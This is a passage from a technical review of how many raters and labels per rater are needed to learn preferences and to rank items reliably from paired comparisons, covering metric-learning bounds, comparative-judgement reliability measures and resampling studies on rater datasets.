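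The constants can still be large when preferences are strong. In the three-rater example, this correction needs about 40 repeats per rater before its expected value favours the right item. Another of their methods draws a random number of repeats for each rater. In simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24 repeats, but a few raters still had to repeat the comparison many more times.

The difference between average choices and average scores also matters for training language models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the ratio of the best achievable average utility to a trained model's average utility. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about β for two standard training methods and about β/2 for the best possible method, where β measures how strongly choices follow utilities. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment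 with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find that a single model serves a mixed population best when it uses the average reward across user types, and that learning this average requires extra information about the annotators.

If the item vectors are known, raters may not need to give more than one label each. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) takes a rater's utility to be the inner-product score described earlier, with known item vectors and rater vectors of length 1. It also assumes that, for any chosen direction, the study can find a pair of items whose difference points that way. If the directions are random, the average of those in which a rater prefers the first item points along that rater's vector. Averaging over raters therefore recovers the average rater vector, and with it the ranking by average utility, from one label per person.

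One label per person is not enough to measure how much raters differ. If half of them have a certain vector and the other half its exact opposite, every question splits the population evenly, whatever the vector is. Ge and colleagues prove that two labels per rater, on different pairs, identify the whole distribution of rater vectors. Researchers could then choose items that avoid very unequal outcomes. They would know how many people hold each kind of preference, but with two labels from each person, they would still know little about any individual's preferences.

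### Locating each rater in the ideal-point model

In the ideal-point model, which Jamieson and Nowak analyze, each rater ranks items by their distance from a personal ideal point in a space of d features. The ideal point need not match any real item. For example, if a rater's ideal is (2.8, 1.2) in the two-dimensional space used earlier for the five essays, the rater ranks them B, C, A, D, E by ordinary distance. An inner-product score could not put B first, because the five essays lie on a straight line and the score can only rise or fall steadily along it.

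Ordinary distance treats all features as equally important and independent. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) give the example of a shoe buyer who might want one material at $50 and a different one at $200. They therefore learn the distance as well as the ideal point. The squared distance from item x to ideal point u becomes (x − u)ᵀM(x − u), where M is a symmetric d × d matrix called the metric. Its diagonal entries weight the features, and the other entries let features interact.

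Xu and Davenport studied one rater at a time. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, let m raters share the same metric while each has a separate ideal point, and assume that the items' positions are known. The difference between a rater's squared distances to items i and j is

xᵢᵀMxᵢ − xⱼᵀMxⱼ + (xᵢ − xⱼ) · v, where v = −2Mu.

The first two terms are the same for all raters, so everyone's labels help to estimate M. The last term contains v, which can be estimated only from that rater's own labels. M has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each rater's v adds d more. If raters could report the difference exactly, a study with m raters would need at least d + d(d + 1)/(2m) answers per rater on average. For d = 10, that is 65 answers from a single rater, or 15.5 from each of ten.

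Real labels show only which item a rater prefers, and are sometimes wrong. For such labels, Canal and colleagues prove that on the order of d + d²/m per rater are enough to predict choices well. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives these numbers of labels per rater for d = 10.

| Raters | Labels for the rater's own position | Rater's share of the labels for the metric | Labels per rater | Total labels |
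|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1,100 |

Adding raters spreads the labels needed to learn the metric over more people, but each rater must still give about d labels, so the total goes up. These numbers show how the requirement scales but are far too low to use as sample sizes. With d = 10 and 100 raters, the constants in the theorem would require more than a million labels per rater to guarantee an excess loss below 0.1. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be much lower.

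If only r combinations of features matter, each rater needs to provide only on the order of r + dr/m labels. With d = 100 features, r = 5 relevant combinations and m = 10,000 raters, this reduces the number of labels per rater from 101 to about five. The proof requires on the order of d² raters, although Canal and colleagues expect that about d would be enough.

They also tested the shared metric on real preferences among 37 colours, described by lightness, redness versus greenness, and blueness versus yellowness. Each of 48 people had judged all 666 pairs in both orders. With fewer than about 20 labels per person, a shared metric predicted held-out choices slightly better than a separate metric for each person. With many labels, the separate metrics did better. This suggests that people weigh the features somewhat differently, so that sharing a metric helps when labels are scarce but introduces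 an error that more labels cannot remove. A separate metric also takes unusually few labels to learn here, because there are only three features.

When the item positions are unknown too, as in the latent-embedding methods described at the start, the requirement has a similar form. *Preference Completion* (2015) considers a table of m raters' scores for N items. The table has rank r, meaning that r numbers per rater and r per item can reproduce it. Apart from logarithmic factors, r(1 + N/m) labels per rater are necessary and sufficient. For 1,000 items and rank 10, this gives 110 labels per rater with 100 raters, 20 with 1,000 and 11 with 10,000. Learning the item positions takes many more raters than learning the metric did in the example above, but the minimum per rater is again about ten labels.

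### Too few labels per rater

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, nothing can be learned about the metric if every rater gives d or fewer answers, even with infinitely many raters and exact answers. A platform with millions of users therefore cannot, in general, learn the metric from two or three labels per user.

The reason is that each new rater adds d unknowns, so a rater who gives at most d answers adds at least as many unknowns as answers. Even if an analyst assumes a wrong metric, they can place that rater's ideal point so that it explains all the answers perfectly. Every possible metric therefore fits the data equally well. The result requires that the differences between compared items point in independent directions, except for comparisons that form a loop, and this is true of almost every finite set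 of items.

For d = 10, 55 raters who each give 11 exact answers about suitably chosen pairs can determine the metric, but a million raters who each give ten answers cannot. The theorem makes no assumption about how ideal points are distributed in the population, so researchers who have reliable knowledge of that distribution might learn something from fewer labels.

Raters can also contribute with fewer labels when the items have low-dimensional structure. Items often fall into categories, and those in one category may vary along only a few directions. If a rater compares items that all lie in an r-dimensional subspace, a point inside that subspace can stand in for the rater's ideal point. The rater then adds r unknowns instead of d, and r + 1 exact answers can help determine the metric within the subspace. Wang and colleagues estimate this part of the metric separately for each subspace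 and then solve for the full metric that fits all the parts. This works only if the subspaces together cover all the ways in which features can interact. If they are lines, the method needs at least d(d + 1)/2 of them, or 55 when d = 10.

In simulations with ten features and items on 80 lines, two noisy labels per rater were enough to recover the metric well if enough raters judged each line. More labels per rater improved the estimate. The method also worked when items lay slightly off the lines, but it could become inaccurate when they lay further away. Wang and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, so it remains unclear how closely real items lie along such lines.

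Even when this method succeeds, it recovers only what the raters share. Two labels per person are still too few to locate any one rater's ideal point in ten dimensions.

### Dividing one budget

The two sets of results favor opposite designs because they concern different errors. Adding raters improves estimates of what the population shares, such as an average preference or a common metric, though learning the metric also requires a minimum number of labels from each person. Collecting more labels per rater improves estimates of each individual's preferences. The table shows the results of both formulas for a budget of about 1,200 labels, with the variances used above and d = 10.

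| Raters | Labels per rater | Standard error of the population average | Labels per rater suggested by d + d²/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 0.017 | 10.3 |
| 109 | 11 | 0.025 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.066 | 18.3 |

The first design gives the most accurate average but has far too few labels per rater to estimate each rater's preferences. The last design estimates the preferences of its twelve raters well but describes the population poorly. The middle design just reaches the suggested number of labels per rater, and its standard error is about one and a half times that of the first. Since d + d²/m leaves out constants, real raters would probably need more than 11 labels each, so the budget would cover fewer raters.

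A study can also have a large group of people give a few labels each to estimate the population average, and a smaller group give enough labels to learn the metric. Once the metric is known, a held-out rater needs labels only to find a personal ideal point, which takes on the order of d labels regardless of how many people took part before.

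## Reliability studies of human comparison data

Schools that rank essays by comparison have to decide in advance how many comparisons to pay for, and the theoretical guarantees are too loose to be useful for this decision. Education researchers have instead measured reliability in more than a hundred real ranking exercises, with widely varying numbers of raters, items and labels.

Most of these exercises use comparative judgement, in which raters compare pairs of essays or other work and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a scale. The method suits qualities that are hard to break down into marking criteria, such as how well a student understands a concept. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) describes a use outside schools, in which 142 Brazilian legislators compared pairs of ministries to show which cabinet posts their parties would prefer.

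Comparisons per item can be counted in two ways, because each comparison involves two items. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, has a standard request that a school submitting 100 pieces of work make 1,000 comparisons. That is ten comparisons for every item submitted, but each item appears in 20. Here, an item's "appearances" means the number of comparisons that include it.

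### Scale separation reliability

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every score a standard error. Scale separation reliability (SSR) uses these errors to estimate how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the items:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.9, SSR is (4 − 0.81)/4, or 0.80.

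If the standard errors are right and both scores and errors follow a normal distribution, about 82% of pairs of items are in their true order at an SSR of 0.70, 85% at 0.80 and 90% at 0.90. Even a very reliable scale can therefore have many neighbouring items in the wrong order.

SSR also depends on how much the items differ, so two sets of scores can be equally precise but have different SSRs. With an MSE of 0.4, SSR is 0.88 for a set of essays whose true scores have a variance of 3, and 0.56 for a set with a variance of 0.5.

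When each item appears in few comparisons, the fitted model tends to exaggerate the differences between items. Hamilton and Tawn warn that this bias raises the standard reliability measures, and that adaptive selection can make it much worse. Shrinkage in comparative judgement usually subtracts 0.3 of a win from an item that always wins and adds 0.3 to one that always loses, with smaller adjustments for items in between.

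The standard errors are calculated as if all labels were independent, which is a more basic problem for choosing the number of raters. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels from ten people, this assumption made the standard error 4.6 times too small. SSR has the same weakness because its formula does not depend on who gave each label.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, propose a replacement that compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty in a Bayesian fit. In their simulations, the new measure rose with the accuracy of the ranking. However, their model pools each pair's outcomes across raters, so the measure also leaves out between-rater variance.

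### Split-half reliability and the Spearman-Brown correction

Split-half reliability (SHR), the stability test mentioned earlier, does take account of who gave each label. An analyst randomly splits the raters into two halves, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each half's labels, and correlates the two sets of scores. The analyst repeats this with new random splits, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and reports the mean or median correlation. Lasting differences in taste between raters tend to make the two halves' scores differ, which lowers the correlation.

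The split has to divide the raters rather than the items. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues point out in *Scale Separation Reliability* (2017) that dividing the items would break up many of the compared pairs and could leave some items without a score.

SHR understates the reliability of the full ranking because each group supplies only half of the labels. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 7 and each group's scores contain independent errors with a variance of 3. The two groups then correlate at 7/(7 + 3) = 0.70. Combining them halves the error variance to 1.5, so two full-sized sets of raters would correlate at 7/(7 + 1.5) = 0.82. The Spearman-Brown correction makes this adjustment directly from the split-half correlation ρ:

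corrected reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

For k times as much data, the formula becomes kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Researchers can use it to estimate how many judgements they need to reach a target reliability. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models judged candidate responses to 300 situations. Their judgements correlated at 0.36 when they scored the responses separately and at 0.71 when they compared them directly. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about seven judge calls per candidate with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons. This assumes that further calls are as independent of one another as the two models' judgements were, which is unlikely if one model answers repeatedly.

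The correction may not apply to comparative judgement. It was designed to predict the reliability of a longer test from that of a shorter one with similar questions. In comparative judgement, the analyst is adding raters, whose labels enter a nonlinear model that can exaggerate differences when data are scarce. Kinnear and colleagues say the formula's rationale does not carry over, but they find that the formula works reasonably well in practice. Across their 101 datasets, the median SHR was 0.79, which the correction raises to 0.88, close to the median SSR of 0.91.

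### When the two coefficients disagree

Verhavert and colleagues compared SSR with split-half correlations in 27 datasets, splitting each up to 1,000 times. They compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the two halves, so that both measures used the same amount of data, and the differences averaged close to zero. For a single dataset, however, the difference could be as large as about 0.3 in either direction once they allowed for sampling error. They consider this small, but it means that an SSR of 0.80 could accompany a correlation of only 0.50 between two groups of raters.

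Kinnear and colleagues found a more extreme case in an unpublished study with nine novice raters, where SSR was 0.76 but SHR was only 0.26. The Spearman-Brown correction raises SHR to 0.41, so halving the data explains only a small part of the gap. Splitting nine raters leaves groups of four and five, in which individual preferences can dominate the scores. Kinnear and colleagues cite earlier advice to recruit at least ten raters for this reason.

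Verhavert and colleagues' data also include items that different groups judged separately.

| Items | Raters | Labels per rater | Appearances per item | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 CVs | 7 recruitment consultants | 66 | 22 | 0.88 |
| 42 CVs | 51 students | 6 | 15 | 0.62 |
| 42 CVs | 50 students | 6 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 22 medical students' self-reflections | 9 professors | 23 | 19 | 0.77 |
| 22 medical students' self-reflections | 35 laypeople | 9 | 30 | 0.67 |

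The consultants' CVs had more appearances, but the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that 22 appearances would have raised the students' SSR only to between 0.71 and 0.74. For the self-reflections, the laypeople supplied more labels than the professors but had a lower SSR. Expertise probably explains much of the difference, since experts are more likely to share criteria and apply them consistently.

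The table does not show that seven raters are better than fifty. Each CV appeared 22 times in the consultants' comparisons, but at most seven people made those comparisons (K ≤ 7), and SSR is calculated as if the 22 judgments were independent. Another seven consultants might have produced a noticeably different ranking, and only a second group or a split-half analysis could show whether they would.

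### Guidelines of 10 to 41 appearances

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, examined 49 assessments to find which study features predict SSR. The assessments had between 4 and 127 raters, averaging 29, and between 6 and 1,089 items. Of the features tested, only the number of appearances per item was significantly related to SSR. An SSR of 0.70 required 10 to 14 appearances per item, and 0.90 required 26 to 37.

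The second range is about 2.6 times the first, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that going from 0.70 to 0.90 takes 3.9 times as much data. The difference may arise because the meta-analysis compares different assessments. Those that reached 0.90 may have had more varied items or more consistent raters, and so needed fewer appearances than a typical assessment would. If a pilot study gives an SSR of 0.70, collecting 2.6 times as many comparisons may therefore not raise it to 0.90.

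Verhavert and colleagues also found that assessments by experts or by students' peers were more likely than assessments by novices to reach the point where reliability stops improving noticeably.

Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41 appearances per item for the SSR itself to be trustworthy. They used a simulation, where the true scores are known, to compare SSR with the real reliability, defined as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores.

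Crompvoets and colleagues simulated sets of 20, 30, 50 and 100 items, with true variances from 0 to 3, and generated 100 datasets for each combination. Each dataset began with a loop of comparisons linking all the items and continued with random pairs until each item had appeared 200 times on average. They refitted the model after every comparison and found the point at which the lower end of the 95% range of scale separation reliability (SSR) was no more than 0.10 below the true reliability.

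The recommended 41 appearances come from the most demanding case, with 20 items and a true variance of 0.5. Larger or more varied sets usually needed fewer. Stricter margins needed many more appearances: 72 for a margin of 0.05, 112 for 0.03 and over 200 for 0.01.

Crompvoets and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking from fewer than 41 appearances may be good enough, but they argue that this cannot be reliably confirmed with SSR. Their simulated raters all shared the same true scores, so their recommendation of 41 appearances ensures an accurate SSR only when raters have no lasting differences in taste. It also does not specify how many people should supply those appearances.

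### The 101 datasets

Kinnear and colleagues carried out a larger and more varied meta-analysis. They searched for studies published since 2010, screened 1,538 papers and requested the original comparison data for 102 eligible ones. They obtained data for 33 of these and for eight further reports, giving 101 datasets. About three-quarters came from education, and the others ranged from food tasting to images of eruptions on the Sun.

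The datasets had medians of 40 items, 22 raters and 42 labels per rater. Labels per rater ranged from three, for tasters of cold-brew coffee, to 1,000, for doctoral students judging the difficulty of mathematics questions. Kinnear and colleagues recalculated both reliability coefficients for all 101 datasets. SSR exceeded 0.70 in 96 of them, but SHR in only 68.

To see what affects reliability, they analysed the 64 datasets known not to use adaptive selection, which inflates SSR. Their regressions predict each reliability coefficient from the logarithms of the numbers of raters, comparisons and items. The table shows the predicted change in reliability when one of these numbers increases tenfold and the other two stay the same.

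| Tenfold increase in | Change in SSR | Change in SHR |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | −0.02 (p = 0.46) | +0.08 (p = 0.16) |
| Comparisons | +0.10 (p < 0.001) | +0.11 (p = 0.07) |
| Items | −0.06 (p = 0.003) | −0.09 (p = 0.04) |

The number of raters did not significantly predict either coefficient, so Kinnear and colleagues removed it from the model. They conclude that the number of appearances per item matters instead.

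That conclusion is better supported for SSR than for SHR. With the total number of comparisons fixed, ten times as many raters each give a tenth as many labels, so the row for raters estimates the effect of having more raters with fewer labels each. For SHR, the estimated gain is 0.08, nearly as large as the gain from ten times as many comparisons. Its standard error is 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.20, which includes both no effect and a large one. Theory predicts that extra raters should raise SHR when tastes differ and that SSR should miss much of the benefit. The estimates fit this pattern but don't confirm it.

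When Kinnear and colleagues used appearances per item as the only predictor, their regressions gave these lines:

SSR = 0.76 + 0.07 × log₁₀(appearances)

SHR = 0.46 + 0.15 × log₁₀(appearances)

At 20 appearances, the predicted SSR is 0.85 and the predicted SHR is about 0.66, or 0.79 after the Spearman-Brown correction. Without the correction, the predicted SHR reaches 0.70 only at about 40 appearances. Each fitted line explains little more than a quarter of the variation between datasets, so studies with the same number of appearances can differ greatly in reliability.

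In three food-tasting datasets, samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza had more than 100 appearances each, yet SSR stayed below 0.80. With that many appearances, the squared standard errors should be about 0.04 or less, so the estimated scores must have had a standard deviation below about 0.45, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 in most comparative judgement studies. If some people love a coffee that others dislike, their choices partly cancel out and the scores end up close together.

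### The threshold of 0.80

Researchers have traditionally accepted an SSR of 0.70. Kinnear and colleagues recommend 0.80, because SSR tends to be higher than the agreement between separate groups of raters. On their fitted line, SHR = 1.961 × SSR − 0.990, an SSR of 0.70 corresponds to a split-half correlation (SHR) of 0.38, or 0.55 after the Spearman-Brown correction. An SSR of 0.80 corresponds to 0.58, or 0.73 after correction.

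They also tested the threshold without the correction. For each dataset, they repeatedly split the raters in half, calculated SSR from one half and correlated the two halves' scores. The median correlation was above 0.70 in 32 of the 35 datasets with a median SSR above 0.80, and in 25 of the 26 with a median SSR above 0.85. An SSR above 0.80 therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that an equally large new group of raters would produce scores that correlate above 0.70 with the existing ones.

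In *Howzat?* (2024), judges compared programming hints written by people and by AI. The reliabilities for its four tasks were 0.73, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.60. Three of these pass the old threshold, but none passes the new, higher one.

### Ten comparisons or twenty appearances

Kinnear and colleagues write in their abstract that "collecting ten comparisons for every representation is generally sufficient", where a representation is an item. Ten here is the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items, not the number of comparisons that each item appears in. In the body of the paper, they define these two quantities separately and recommend at least 10 for the first and, because each comparison involves two items, an average of at least 20 for the second. In their conclusion, they also recommend collecting ten times as many decisions as there are items.

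The guideline for 100 items is therefore 1,000 comparisons, the same as No More Marking's standard request. The table gives all the recommendations in the same units.

| Source | Aim | Appearances per item | Comparisons for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | SSR of 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | SSR of at least 0.80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | SSR of 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
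| Crompvoets and colleagues | SSR close to the true reliability | 41 | 2,050 |

Kinnear and colleagues call their guideline more lenient than earlier advice. But in these units it falls between the two ranges from the 2019 meta-analysis, as expected for a target of 0.80, so the two meta-analyses broadly agree.

The two ways of counting are easy to confuse. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, published by the comparative judgement platform RM Compare, presents the guideline as a fall from 26–37 comparisons per item to "as few as 10". Jayasinghe and colleagues likewise describe it as ten judgements per script. A planner who took this to mean ten appearances per item would collect only 500 comparisons for 100 items, instead of 1,000. If 1,000 comparisons gave an SSR of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that 500 would give 0.67.

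Kinnear and colleagues' advice for new kinds of task, where they suggest collecting enough data to report SHR as well, is similarly ambiguous. They give the requirement as 20 appearances per item but explain it as multiplying the number of items by 20, which would give each item 40 appearances. Each item needs 40 if each half of the raters is to meet the main guideline by itself.

Twenty appearances per item has also been tested less on very large sets. At that rate, 400 comparisons can cover about half of the 780 possible pairs among 40 items, but 10,000 comparisons can cover only 2% of the pairs among 1,000 items. Only four of the 101 datasets had more than 1,000 items, and Kinnear and colleagues say they would need more such data to find out whether reliability is lower for sets of that size.

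### Adding raters one at a time

The guidelines above are stated in numbers of comparisons, but Clark and colleagues' data on photographs of 82 men provide a more direct test of the number of raters. Each rater made 82 comparisons and saw every photograph twice, so ten raters gave each photograph 20 appearances. The 56 students in the laboratory study gave each photograph 112 appearances, and the 96 Americans in a second, online study gave each 192.

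Clark and colleagues measured consistency with an index based on Elo ratings. Before each comparison, the current ratings predict that the higher-rated photograph will win. The simple index is the share of correct predictions, so random choices would give about 0.5. A weighted version gives more weight to comparisons between photographs with very different ratings. Neumann and Clark (2019) illustrate the difference in *EloChoice*, a tutorial for the software, with an example in which four of ten predictions are wrong. The simple index is 0.60, but the weighted one is 0.43 if the errors have the largest rating differences and 0.74 if they have the smallest.

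To find out how many raters were enough, Clark and colleagues calculated the weighted index from the first rater's labels, then recalculated it after adding each remaining rater's. The index levelled off after about 30 raters in the laboratory study and about 40 in the online study. They suggest that these numbers could be the minimum needed for a fairly stable ranking.

The paper plots the average index over 100 random sequences, but these seem to have been different orders of the comparisons, not of the raters. According to the paper, raters entered in their original order, and the documentation for the software function, Neumann's *raterprog*, confirms that it keeps this order unless the user chooses to shuffle the raters. The position of the plateau may therefore depend on which raters took part first. Drawing many random subsets of raters would show how much it varies.

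The position of the plateau also seems to depend on how many raters are plotted. Neumann and Clark applied the same method to ten of the laboratory raters and judged that five might be enough. The apparent plateau came at 5 of 10 raters, about 30 of 56 and about 40 of 96. The first two figures come from the same study of the same photographs, so they cannot both be the number of raters the task requires.

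The index levels off partly because it averages over all the comparisons so far, including the earliest ones, when the ratings were still poor. Suppose the ratings predict 60% of the first 400 comparisons correctly and 78% of all later ones. The simple index would be 0.69 after ten raters, 0.75 after 30 and 0.76 after 56, even though the predictions stopped improving after the fifth rater. Weighting reduces this effect, because early differences in rating are small, but does not remove it.

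The index can also stop rising while the final scores are still improving. Each comparison can change a rating by up to 100 points, however many comparisons came before, so the ratings keep fluctuating and their predictions stop getting more accurate. The final scores are averages over many random orders, which removes most of this fluctuation, so they can keep improving with more raters.

Clark and colleagues could check the scores against an outside measure, the men's grip strength and body size. They recalculated the scores using only the first half and then only the first quarter of the laboratory raters.

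| Raters | Appearances per photograph | Correlation with grip strength | Correlation with body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 112 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 28 | 56 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Comparison scores from 28 raters correlated with strength and size about as closely as average seven-point ratings from all 56 people did (0.40 and 0.60). Clark and colleagues therefore suggest that comparisons may require only half as many participants as ratings. But removing half of the raters lowered both correlations significantly, so accuracy was still improving between 28 and 56 raters, although the consistency index had levelled off at around 30.

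The laboratory and online scores correlated at 0.97, even though one group was made up of British students and the other of American adults with an average age of 33. With agreement this close, more raters could improve the ranking of perceived strength only slightly. Random error also explains little of the gap between perceived and measured strength, because removing all of it would raise the correlation with grip strength only from 0.44 to about 0.45.

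## Resampling experiments that remove raters or labels

Clark and colleagues imitated a smaller study by recalculating their strength scores from half of their raters. Other researchers do this more systematically. They start with far more labels than usual, remove some, and measure how much the conclusion changes, which depends on what they remove.

### Four ways to thin a dataset

In the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, which gives 43,050 judgements on each safety question. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation, so researchers can remove many raters or labels from DICES and still have more per conversation than usual.

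| Method | What remains of DICES | Shortage it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nine labels in ten at random | 123 raters with about 35 labels each | Many raters with little time | The effect of a small panel |
| Delete 111 whole raters | 12 raters with 350 labels each | Few recruits | Bias in the original recruitment |
| Cap each rater at 35 labels | 123 raters with 35 labels each | Short sessions | Practice and fatigue |
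| Train on 111 raters, test on the other 12 | All labels, in two groups | Users who arrive after training | Users unlike anyone recruited |

The first two methods leave a similar total number of labels, and about 12 per conversation, but they simulate very different studies. With the variances used earlier (0.20 within raters and 0.05 between them), the variance formula gives a population average a standard error of 0.021 after random deletion and 0.065 after removing whole raters. Random deletion is therefore a poor way to estimate how a panel of 12 would perform.

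When each rater gives only a few labels, deleting labels at random also removes many raters. If every visitor to a website votes three times, deleting 90% of the votes removes about 73% of the visitors, because all three of their votes are deleted.

A cap on labels per rater matters most when some raters label far more than others, since it removes labels only from the most active. In DICES, where every rater gave the same number of labels, a cap is almost the same as random deletion. Neither method exactly reproduces a short session, because some of the remaining labels come from late in a long session, when the rater was more practised or more tired.

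Testing on held-out raters shows whether a model trained on some people's labels also works for others. In DICES, the held-out raters are still Americans recruited for the same project. Holding out a whole group is a harder test. Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, trained a classifier on comparisons of synthetic speech in some Indian languages and tested it on five others. It predicted the listener's preferred recording 86.1% of the time, but its inputs were the same listener's judgements of intelligibility, expressiveness and four other qualities. The result suggests that listeners combine these qualities in similar ways. It does not suggest that a model could predict a new listener's tastes from the recordings alone.

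### Agreement with the full dataset

The simplest way to score a ranking learned after removing raters or labels is to compare it with the ranking learned from the full dataset. This overstates its accuracy, because both rankings are learned partly from the same labels.

Suppose one rater's average has variance V around the population's average. The mean over r raters drawn from a study's m raters then has variance V/r around the population's average, but only V/r − V/m around the mean of all m. Comparing the subsample with the full set of raters therefore understates the error variance by a fraction r/m, which is half when r is half of m and 5% when an analyst draws 100 raters from 2,000.

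Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, used such a comparison to decide that five people should rate each social media comment. In a pilot, ten people rated each of 200 comments, and each comment's score was the share of its raters who called it at least moderately toxic. After two ratings, the running score had come within 10% of the ten-person score for 37% of the comments, and after five ratings it had done so for 78%.

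Every comment's score would have converged by the tenth rating, whatever people thought of the comment. If half of the population would call a comment toxic, the score from five raters has a standard error of 0.16 around the score from ten raters that include those five, but 0.22 around the share of the population that would call it toxic. The pilot shows diminishing returns from adding raters, but it doesn't show that five people are enough to measure opinion about a comment.

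The same caution applies when analysts remove items. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) starts with 100 test items per dataset with human preferences between pairs of models, and reports results for 1,000 random test sets of 50 items and 1,000 of 25. No set of 50 reversed the preference found with all 100, and at 25 the preference reversed only in the most extreme sets for a few comparisons. This is good evidence that 50 items would usually have led to the same decision as 100, but the decision from 100 could itself be wrong when two models are close.

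Removing comparisons and removing people can also have very different effects. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to compare Chinese paintings in each of three categories. The experts judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs per category. In a separate proxy experiment, a ranking from that many pairs correlated at 0.986 with one from all the pairs. But when the researchers split the five experts into two groups, the groups' rankings correlated at only 0.836 on average. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups of experts shared no labels, while the smaller set of pairs was part of the larger one. Still, the choice of experts probably affected the ranking more than the missing pairs did.

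### Three bootstrap schemes

A bootstrap simulates repeated studies by drawing from one dataset with replacement, so the same item or rater can appear more than once. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) use it in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* to study how many labels a test needs to distinguish a better model from a worse one.

The simulation builds both models from human labels. For each test, it draws a set of "gold" labels and then a second set for the same items, which serves as model A's answers, so A behaves like another human panel. It creates model B in the same way but replaces a fraction ε of B's answers at random. It then scores both models against the gold labels, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with a null case that mixes the two models' answers. Since B is worse, the p-value should be close to zero,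 and a value above 0.05 means the test failed to detect a real difference.

The three schemes differ in how they draw the raters:

1. **Items and raters independently.** Draw the items, then draw one panel of K raters, and use that panel's labels for every item. A strict rater therefore affects the whole test. This requires a dataset in which everyone judged everything, such as DICES.
2. **Raters within each item.** Draw the items, then draw K new raters for each one from the people who judged it. A strict rater on one item need not appear on the next, so individual habits tend to average out.
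3. **Batches that share raters.** Draw batches of items, draw items within each batch, then draw K raters for the batch and use their labels for all of its items. Habits persist within a batch but not across batches.

Pandita and colleagues applied the first scheme to DICES, the third to the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues' main study, and the second to both of these datasets and the one from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). In Kumar and colleagues' study, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments in batches of 20, with five ratings per comment. For *D3CODE*, 4,309 people in 21 countries judged the offensiveness of 4,554 comments. Each person judged 40 comments, and each comment has at least 24 labels, three from each of eight world regions.

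The table shows the smallest tested budget, N × K, that gave a p-value below 0.05 for at least one value of K. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common gold answer. Mean absolute error (MAE) compares the full distributions of answers.

| Data and measure | ε | Labels needed with raters drawn anew for each item | Labels needed with raters tracked across items |
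|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 0.3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 0.2 | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, MAE | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, MAE | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 0.3 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, MAE | 0.3 | 500 | 1,000 |

For DICES, "tracked" means one panel for the whole test, and for the toxicity data it means one panel per batch. In the first row, the budget is 40 raters on each of 125 conversations both with and without tracking, but the p-value is 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it. In the second row, tracking makes the difference undetectable at every budget tested. On the toxicity data, tracking raised the budget from 500 to 2,500 labels for accuracy and three other measures.

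The variance formula predicts such increases when the same people judge many items. The exact ratios are less certain because the tested budgets jumped from 500 to 1,000 to 2,500. The true increase on the toxicity data could be from just over twofold to nearly tenfold.

The results for large K also depend on drawing the same people more than once. A draw of 100 from the 123 DICES raters contains about 69 different people. For the toxicity data, the best K for MAE with batches was 20, but only five people rated each comment, so those 20 draws don't measure what 20 different people would have thought.

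### DICES with five raters

Pandita and colleagues also cut DICES to five raters, kept all the conversations, and repeated the experiment as if this were the original dataset. The p-values then behaved much like those from the toxicity data, with separate curves for different budgets. The researchers suggest that the small number of raters in both datasets may explain this similarity, but they describe only the pattern in the plots and do not give a required budget.

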